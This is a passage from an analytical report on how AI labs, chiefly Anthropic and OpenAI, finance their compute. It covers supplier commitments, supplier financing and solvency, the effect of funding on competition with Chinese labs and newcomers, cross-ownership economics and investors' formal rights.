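If Anthropic bought only enough compute for the 10th percentile of demand, this ratio would be 0.1 and *o* would be nine times *u*. It would then accept losing a dollar on idle compute only if that avoided nine dollars of missed profit, and a company growing this fast does not behave that way.

 

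Amodei's remark makes more sense as a solvency test. Anthropic can order enough computing power for a better outcome than the 10th percentile, as long as it could still pay its suppliers if growth turned out that badly. The more equity it has raised, the more computing power it can order and still be able to pay if growth is poor.

### Why suppliers want minimum payments

Suppose a supplier spends $10 billion on a site whose chips will be useful for about five years, and needs $2.5 billion a year to earn a return (the numbers are invented). If the lab leaves after two years, the supplier has collected only $5 billion and is left with two-year-old chips. The lab could also threaten to leave unless the supplier cut its price. A minimum-spend commitment removes most of that risk, because the lab promises to pay at least a fixed sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Natural gas producers have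 long used similar "take-or-pay" contracts to finance pipelines and wells.

Equity makes a lab better able to keep its promise to pay suppliers, because shareholders can't demand their money back. If the lab fails, shareholders get nothing until its suppliers and lenders have been paid. A lab that had borrowed the same cash would owe it to lenders, who would compete with suppliers for whatever was left.

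Small suppliers depend most on a lab's contracts, because they have to borrow against them. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts was between 1.5% and 4.1% of revenue for Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, but about 23 times revenue for the data centre company Nscale. Nscale can't fund that much building from its own earnings, so its lenders are in effect relying on Anthropic.

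### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The total commitments Anthropic reported grew with almost every version of its prospectus. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* says Reuters saw a confidential draft in September that listed at least $518 billion in planned spending with six partners. The 2 November amendment listed $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, and the 10 November amendment raised that to $900.9 billion. The September figure covered fewer partners, so not all of the increase since then is new spending.

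According to EconoTimes, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The other $449.3 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

The commitments to the three largest cloud companies, which add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total, are the hardest to escape. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its Google contract, it must pay Google the shortfall, according to the draft prospectus cited in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). The Amazon contract works the same way.

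| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out for Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only a serious breach that Google fails to fix | Sean; Zinner |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | Sean; Zinner |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A serious breach, or any part of the capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered | Sean; Zinner |
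| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice after January and March 2027 | Zinner |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Not reported | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Google and others (TPU capacity) | Estimated $125 to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery, pricing and deployment conditions | Zinner |

The Google cloud figure was $114.5 billion in the October filing, and Anthropic raised it a week later. The $900.9 billion total excludes the last row because Anthropic left that estimate out of its table of obligations. Including that row would take the total past $1 trillion.

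Some of the $900.9 billion is in contracts that a party can end or that depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can find financing or a site. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), relaying another newsletter's reading of the 2 November amendment, puts the value of these contracts at $213.8 billion. That leaves roughly $682 billion, about three quarters of the $895.4 billion then outstanding, in contracts without such terms.

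### The SpaceXAI agreements

SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, could supply capacity quickly because it already had large data centres full of Nvidia chips. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The companies have since expanded the deal. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's combined minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would average per year.

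But the $120.5 billion is a maximum. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so the agreements could end as early as about April and June. This lets Anthropic cut its bills cheaply if demand weakens, but it also lets SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, take the capacity back much faster than Anthropic could build a replacement.

The contract also exposes SpaceX to financial risk. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that its yearly value equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify what costs SpaceXAI would still have to cover after a cancellation.

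### How much less OpenAI discloses

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders must estimate its obligations from announcements and press reports. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In July The Information reported a figure of more than $665 billion. The first figure is probably an ambition, the second a spending plan and the third a total of signed contracts.

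OpenAI's reported or announced agreements include $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and about $138 billion with Amazon. Together these come to about $688 billion, which leaves no room within The Information's total for OpenAI's many smaller suppliers. Some of the headline sums may therefore not be binding minimums.

On the reported figures, Anthropic has promised $900.9 billion, about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI has promised a similar multiple of its own revenue. For OpenAI, though, there is no public payment schedule or list of the contracts it could leave, so outsiders cannot tell how much it must pay next year.

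### Chip rent paid with notes

Some suppliers also extend credit to the labs they supply, an arrangement called supplier financing. The clearest example is an agreement between Anthropic and Broadcom that took effect on 31 March 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. According to Rijo, Anthropic can pay these fees by issuing notes to Broadcom, up to a total of $42 billion. Broadcom then accepts debt in place of rent, without lending Anthropic any cash.

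The notes normally carry 9% interest a year. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the principal instead of collecting it, so the debt compounds. If Anthropic issued $1 billion of notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion

Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry a 13% interest rate, at which the same $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion. Rent comes due gradually, so interest wouldn't compound on the whole $42 billion from the first day. If Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of notes at the end of every quarter for five years, it would owe about $52 billion at the end, including $10 billion in interest.

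Nine percent is expensive for a company with more than $100 billion in the bank, and Anthropic may never use much of the facility. It agreed to these terms before its two largest share sales, when the notes were probably worth more to it as a guarantee that it could take delivery of the chips even if fundraising went badly.

Outside lenders finance the chips too. Augment described a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging in June 2026. A separate company would borrow the money, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect lenders holding the safest portions of the debt against a fall in the chips' resale value. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose money on both its own notes and that guarantee.

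### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in total. The $70.7 billion due over the following twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate and a little over half of the combined cash and short-term investments.

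Revenue also has to cover salaries and everything else. Anthropic's operating costs in the quarter were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting $9.9 billion of compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash donation charges leaves about $5.7 billion, or $22.7 billion a year. If neither revenue nor these other costs changed, the year would look like this:

$67.8 billion − $22.7 billion − $70.7 billion = −$25.6 billion

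Next year's bill isn't a serious threat to Anthropic. The cash it held in September would cover the bill five times over, and it raised roughly $117 billion more by selling shares in November.

The obligations are harder to meet after the first twelve months, when they average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue stayed flat throughout that period, Anthropic would be about $260 billion short in total. Its cash, including the November money, is about $249 billion, so it would run out shortly before the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half at once and stayed there, it would run out around the middle of 2029. To meet every payment without drawing on its cash, Anthropic would need revenue of about $129 billion a year on average, a little under twice the third-quarter pace.

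This rough calculation leaves out tax, investment income and contracts that Anthropic has yet to sign, and it assumes that Anthropic neither cancels the SpaceXAI agreements nor cuts its research. Revenue also rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this growth was slower than before.

Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while its own commitments are more than 80 times that. Anthropic has been offering discounts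 to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would shift some of the risk to them.

### Are the deals circular?

Critics argue that much of the AI boom is the same money circulating between companies. A chip company invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on compute, and the chip company reports the spending as sales. If most of the boom worked this way, suppliers' revenue would be weak evidence of demand for AI products.

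The charge was much stronger for Anthropic in 2025 than it is now. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, so at least half of that money had to come from investors, including Amazon and Google. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion, almost 1.8 times the roughly $18.8 billion it spent on compute.

Future payments can't come mainly from recycled investment either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have put roughly $52 billion into Anthropic, counting Google's purchase at the listing. Even if Anthropic paid all of that money back to them, it would cover only 19% of the $276.2 billion in minimum payments. Customers or other investors have to supply the rest.

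However, some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy its models for their own use or for their products, and it is unclear how much of its revenue ultimately comes from them. But so many customers spend heavily that the sales are hard to explain as a financial loop. Rijo notes that, as of September, more than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had each spent over $10 million.

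OpenAI's case is harder to judge without published accounts. Amazon promised OpenAI up to $50 billion, and OpenAI has promised to spend about $138 billion on Amazon's cloud services. In October 2025, AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips and met other targets. This is effectively a discount on the chips, paid in stock, and its value depends on how investors react to the sale.

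Circularity is a more serious problem for valuations. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic's shares would drop, and Amazon would have to report a loss on them just as Anthropic became less able to pay it. An investor that is also a supplier can lose on both its investment and its sales for the same reason, so having both diversifies its risk less than it seems to.

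### The telecom precedent

Supplier financing went badly wrong in the telecom industry around 2000. New telephone and internet carriers had raised large sums to build networks, and equipment makers lent them more to increase sales. Lucent, one of the largest manufacturers, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. The loans made its sales look stronger than demand from the carriers' own customers could support. When investors stopped funding the carriers, the manufacturers lost both future orders and the money they had lent.

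In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young broadband carrier. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. A US appeals court later upheld a finding that Lucent had used its position as lender to make Winstar buy equipment it did not yet need, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets.

Broadcom's notes resemble those loans but are larger relative to its revenue. The $42 billion available to a single customer is about two thirds of Broadcom's revenue in its 2025 financial year, whereas Lucent's promises to all its customers were about a quarter of its annual revenue. Many of the carriers had few customers and built networks that stood mostly unused, while Anthropic is short of compute and pays extra to get it at short notice. However, optical fibre stayed useful for decades after the crash, and later owners could buy it cheaply and use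 it, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within several years, so lenders who seized them would recover less.

Financial authorities have worried mostly about the debt. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described how AI companies were moving from funding investment with their cash flow to borrowing for it. The International Monetary Fund's outlook that month listed a reassessment of AI's prospects among the main risks to global growth. Both publications came out before Anthropic signed most of its contracts.

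If Anthropic failed to pay, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could probably absorb the lost sales, which are a small part of their revenue. Akamai and Broadcom would find it much harder, since Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's contracts at 39% of each company's revenue. Companies like Nscale, and whoever had lent them the money to build, would be in the worst position.

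## How funding affects competition between developers

Money helps a lab compete only if the lab can turn it into something customers notice, such as a better model or a more reliable service. Labs mainly buy compute, which is scarce, so one lab's purchases can leave less for the others.

### What the money buys

Only a small part of a lab's compute trains the models that customers use. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. A richer lab can test more ideas before it commits to an expensive model, so comparing only final training runs may understate its advantage.

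Epoch AI also compared Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports from late 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
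| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

At a yearly rate, Anthropic spent about 23 times as much as MiniMax and 16 times as much as Z.ai. It also spent a much larger share on serving customers, because it had far more of them.

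A lab can lose customers if it lacks the compute to serve them, even when its models are good. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits and suffered frequent outages, and that some business clients had moved to competitors. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used the shortage in its fundraising by presenting its larger compute supply as an advantage. Anthropic could later afford expensive short-term compute, but a lab with less cash would have had to turn more customers away.

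Funding also helps labs hire researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts typical pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, pay at the American labs is still about twice as high.

Finally, a well-funded lab can afford to cut prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That is slightly more than its operating loss for the third quarter. But the cuts don't show that investors were subsidising customers. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimates, so prices would fall without any subsidy. Anthropic's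 revenue also exceeded its compute bill, including compute for research.

### How closely capability follows compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their equation is

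ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* × log(*c*) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where *y* is the model's score as a fraction and *c* is its training compute. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole industry, and the developer effect captures what one company consistently does better than others. The remainder is whatever is particular to one model.

By one estimate, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79. A model that scores 50% would therefore be expected to score about 69% with ten times the compute and about 83% with a hundred times.

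At the frontier, compute accounts for most of a model's performance. It accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first part of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last part, which used almost 5,000 times as much compute. But across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the differences in scores. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

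Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell about 50-fold during the period, which helps less well-funded labs. A lab needs enormous sums to be first to a new level of capability, but a later lab can reach the same level for much less.

The data end before labs put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A multiple-choice test also measures little of what AI agents now do for businesses. More compute can produce a better model, but a better model also helps a lab earn and raise money to buy more compute. The developer effect corrects for differences in skill that stay constant, but not for a lab's recent improvement.

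### Compute and results among the leaders

Most of the large differences in compute are between the leading developers and everyone else. The leaders are much closer to each other, and their ranking by compute doesn't match their ranking by capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

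| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet Anthropic had started the year with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute and three quarters of Google DeepMind's. It has probably been catching up since, as Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

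Meta had only about 16% less compute than Anthropic by these estimates, and the ranges overlap so much that Meta may have had more. It has offered star researchers enormous pay packages, but its models rank below Anthropic's on the index. Timing may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Meta turned decisively towards frontier AI only in late 2025. A company can buy chips and hire people within a year, but may take longer to learn how to use them well together.

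Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but considers the model probably inefficient for its size. Once SpaceXAI began renting data centres to Anthropic, Anthropic's customers and investors were paying for compute that a competitor had built to train its own models.

So compute looks close to a requirement for staying at the frontier, without deciding which of the few labs that have it will lead.

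### Chinese labs: months behind, on much less money

Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's broader comparison in April also showed a roughly constant lag in general capability. Yet in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of these Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, combined.

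*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a lab could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It could invent better methods, but richer labs can run more experiments and probably employ stronger researchers. It could copy the leaders' methods, but they can copy its methods too, and a new training run takes months. The most promising approach is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a lab's compute several times more effective, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

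Distillation depends on access to the leaders' models, so the leaders could slow it by keeping their best models to themselves or offering them only to selected customers, but they would lose sales.

Cheap models that trail the leaders by half a year limit what the leaders can charge for older capabilities. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?*, an article by the investment firm Evli, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. But China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. OpenRouter overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, since most Claude users don't go through it, and cheap models bring in little money per request. The businesses that spend the most still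 seem to pay extra for the best model.

Chinese labs have also started to raise much more money. DeepSeek long relied on High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. In June 2026, DeepSeek closed its first outside round, raising about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the top backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

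A second round followed within months. According to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026), citing Reuters, the round reached $15 billion in October, twice DeepSeek's original target, at a valuation of about $75 billion before the new money. It had not yet been formally completed. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found more backers in company registration records in November, including China Mobile, China Telecom and several venture capital firms.

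If the second round closes in full, the two rounds will have brought in about $22 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic raised in one week of November. Tencent is a strategic investor like Amazon or Google, because it sells cloud computing and develops its own models.

More money may help DeepSeek less than it would help an American lab. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China makes far fewer advanced chips of its own. Epoch AI estimated in November that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

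### How large rounds keep newcomers out

A lab with a large funding round can reserve chips and data centres years ahead, and a newcomer can only use what is left. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs* that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for about 15% to 20%, so there was still plenty left.

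But their share could grow quickly. Suppose the two labs have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84% after five years

Epoch AI offers this as an illustration. Before the two labs got that far, their growth would probably slow to the pace at which the industry can make chips.

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. After such a rise, a newcomer can rent about 23% less compute with the same money. By then Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute spending, so money from customers as well as investors was driving up the price.

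Google, one of the most profitable companies in the world, has looked for outside money too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion and might use the money to overtake Anthropic.

Exclusive distribution can be another barrier. When Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI in February 2026, its cloud division AWS also became the exclusive outside cloud provider for OpenAI Frontier, a platform businesses use to build and run AI agents (Fox Business' *OpenAI's $110B funding round draws investment from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank*). At the time, Microsoft's Azure was still the exclusive cloud provider for the interface developers use to access OpenAI's models. That exclusivity soon loosened, and by May AWS was also selling OpenAI's models.

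The Frontier arrangement mainly hurts other cloud providers, which can't offer the product. AWS still sells Claude, which the arrangement allows. The arrangement would threaten rival labs more if AWS had promised to exclude their models or promote OpenAI's ahead of them, but no such promise is publicly known.

A lab can also try to keep investors away from its competitors. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. According to TechCrunch, Sam Altman later said under oath that there was no general ban, but that investors who took an active stake in a competitor would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information.

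Very few investors can put billions into a single lab, so if they obeyed a ban on backing rival labs, a competitor could run short of money. Whatever OpenAI asked for, it didn't have that effect. According to KSL's list of Anthropic's backers, ICONIQ, which led Anthropic's Series F round, has also invested in OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have backed both labs.

### How they let newcomers in

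Anthropic is the best evidence that outside money can lower barriers to entry. It was founded in 2021 without a profitable parent company, but within five years it was competing for the lead with OpenAI and with Google, which had helped fund it.

Google has also backed borrowing for Anthropic's data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic's use. The companies building them have borrowed about $15.2 billion, and Google has promised lenders some protection if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

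The value of a supplier's backing is easier to see in the TPU lease that Broadcom supports, for which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt. The largest part, $24 billion with Broadcom's support, pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion without that support pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, the 2.75-point difference would come to $660 million a year. Broadcom's support saves at most that much, because the supported lenders are also repaid first.

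Google has a reason to help Anthropic grow, even though the two compete, because it sells the chips and cloud services that Anthropic needs. If Google had refused to supply them, Anthropic could have bought more from Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, and Google would have faced nearly the same competitor without earning anything from it. This incentive depends on several suppliers competing for the labs' business. A company that controlled most of the compute would lose much less by refusing to supply a rival. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

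Few newcomers have benefited as much as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that in late 2025, every other company devoted mainly to building models was earning less than $1 billion a year. The suppliers' money has probably made the frontier more competitive by adding a strong third or fourth lab, but the resulting demand for chips makes it harder for more labs to follow.

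### Selling through a competitor's store

Anthropic also relies on strategic investors to reach its customers. According to EconoTimes, 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. That 48% is about $7.8 billion. Businesses use these marketplaces to buy software from many companies through their existing cloud accounts.

Accounting inflates this share a little. As Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains, Anthropic counts the full price that the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud provider's cut as a sales cost. Suppose the provider keeps 20% (an invented figure). Of every $100 of revenue, $48 comes through the marketplaces, and Anthropic keeps $38.40 of that. Its other sales bring in $52, so the marketplaces' share of the money that it keeps is

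38.4 ÷ (38.4 + 52) = 42%

The dependence is still large. OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales, so directly comparing the two labs' revenue overstates Anthropic's relative to OpenAI's.

Cloud marketplaces made it easier for Anthropic to reach large customers. A large company takes months to approve a new supplier, but if it already uses AWS, it can add Claude quickly. OpenAI needed this route less because ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people directly. The marketplaces also make it easier for customers to switch to another developer. Google Cloud sells Claude next to its own Gemini models, and Sacra notes that many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. A newcomer with a better model could also win customers through these marketplaces, provided the cloud company agrees to sell it.

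Anthropic's filing lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both cloud providers and competitors. For now, each of them receives a share of the revenue when it sells Claude, and Amazon and Google also gain as large shareholders.

### Who holds shares in competing labs

Three strategic investors have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has a large stake in Anthropic while building a direct rival.

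| Investor | Interest in OpenAI | Interest in Anthropic | Its own AI models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Promised up to $50 billion, $15 billion of it at first | About 14.5%, plus notes that convert into more shares | Yes, but less advanced than Google's | Fox Business; Cape Fear Advisors; Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, before later rounds diluted it | At least $1 billion invested | Yes, but less advanced than Google's | Microsoft's announcement; Cape Fear Advisors; Epoch AI |
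| Nvidia | Promised $30 billion | At least $10 billion invested | Yes | Fox Business; Cape Fear Advisors; Mertens and colleagues |
| Google | None reported | 13.4% after the listing | Gemini, a direct rival | Cape Fear Advisors; Sacra |

The comparison of the cloud companies' own labs comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Before the listing, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) put Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14%, a figure court documents had confirmed.

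### What owning 14% of a rival does

Economists usually analyse such stakes using a distinction from O'Brien and Salop's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). A shareholder's financial interest, which is its right to part of the profits, affects competition differently from its control, which is its influence over the company's decisions.

Suppose company G owns 14% of company A and both sell AI models (the numbers are invented). G earns $40 from each customer. If it raises its price and loses a customer, there is a 50% chance that the customer goes to A, which then earns $50. Through its shares, G recovers on average

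0.14 × 0.5 × $50 = $3.50

Losing the customer now costs G $36.50 instead of $40, so G has a slightly stronger reason to raise its price. The size of the increase depends on how customers react. In the simplest textbook case, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and A keeps its own price fixed. G then raises its price by half of the $3.50 it recovers, or $1.75. If G owned all of A, it would recover $25 and raise its price by $12.50.

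A supplier also recovers money by selling compute to the developer. If each new customer leads A to buy more compute from G, at an $8 profit to G, G recovers another $4 on average (0.5 × $8). In this example, the supply contract softens competition more than the shares do. This effect of the contract disappears if A serves the new customer with capacity it has already promised to pay for. That could be true of much of Anthropic's use, because of its minimum-spend commitment to Google.

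Control can make a small stake much more harmful. O'Brien and Salop adapted the usual measure of market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, to allow for partial ownership. If G has 30% of the market and A has 20%, the measure rises by:

- 0.14 × 30 × 20 = 84 points if G has only a financial interest;
- 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points if G and A merge;
- (0.14 + 1 ÷ 0.14) × 30 × 20 ≈ 4,370 points if G fully controls A with its 14%.

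The last figure is larger than the one for a merger because, if G made A compete less hard, it would bear only 14% of A's loss but keep all of the extra profit its own business earned. A company that owned all of A would bear the whole loss.

The model takes the competing companies as given, which is a serious limitation here because Google's money helped make Anthropic a strong competitor. Even if the stake makes Google compete slightly less hard, customers may still be better off than with a much weaker Anthropic. The model also deals with profits, but Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so Google's gain from a customer who switches to Anthropic would come mostly through the value of its Anthropic shares. That value depends on what stock market investors expect Anthropic to earn later.

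### The dispute over airline prices

The best-known test of shared ownership comes from US airlines, where the same large fund managers hold shares in most of the competing carriers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared ticket prices on routes where the airlines' owners overlapped to different degrees, and estimated that shared ownership raised prices by 3% to 7% on the average route. To show that ownership was the cause, the paper also used the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares.

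Critics objected mainly to the measure of shared ownership, which also includes the airlines' market shares. Market shares depend on prices and demand, so the measure can move with fares even if shared ownership has no effect on them. Kennedy, O'Brien (who co-wrote the original theory), Song and Waehrer (2017) tried to correct for this and found no evidence that shared ownership raised prices. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) found that the measure's relationship with fares came from the market-share part, not from the parts that describe ownership and control.

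Those criticisms make the airline result weak evidence even for airlines. Applying it to AI labs requires a further inference, because the fund managers held voting shares and the 2018 study assumed that their influence grew with their votes.

### When the shares carry no votes

Google and other strategic investors hold non-voting shares in Anthropic that have the same financial rights as its ordinary shares. In O'Brien and Salop's terms, Google has a financial interest without control. This gives Google a small incentive to compete less hard against Anthropic, but Anthropic has no matching incentive because it owns no part of Google.

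Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and would gain if they stopped undercutting each other's prices, but its Anthropic shares carry no votes, so it can't use them to bring that about. Overlapping stakes like these shouldn't by themselves change what the labs charge.

Investments in AI labs can change how investors run their own businesses. Nvidia decides which customers get scarce chips first, and Amazon decides which models to promote on AWS. An investor with a much larger stake in one lab than in another has a reason to favour the first, and it can do so without any voting rights.

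## What formal rights investors hold

An investor that wants to change what happens inside a lab needs formal control, meaning power that comes from votes, board seats, vetoes or other enforceable rights. Strategic investors have gained very little of it. For example, Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but can't elect any of its directors.

### The rights an investor can buy

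Investors negotiate their rights separately, so two that have paid the same amount can end up with quite different powers.

| Right | What it allows | Example | Does it reach a decision to train or release a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Electing directors, approving mergers and charter changes | Anthropic's Class A shares | Only through the directors |
| Board seat | Voting on whatever the board takes up | The investors' seat at Anthropic before the listing | Yes, with one vote among several |
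| Observer seat | Attending board meetings without voting | Microsoft at OpenAI, until July 2024 | No, but the observer hears plans early and can argue |
| Veto | Blocking a fixed list of actions | Venture investors' vetoes over new senior shares | Rarely, because the lists mostly concern money |
| Information | Receiving accounts and budgets | Most venture investments | No |
| First refusal | Matching another party's offer | Microsoft's former right to supply OpenAI's new compute | Indirectly, by affecting where and when a lab can train |
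| Intellectual property | Using the lab's technology | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Partly, because the investor can sell products built on the models |

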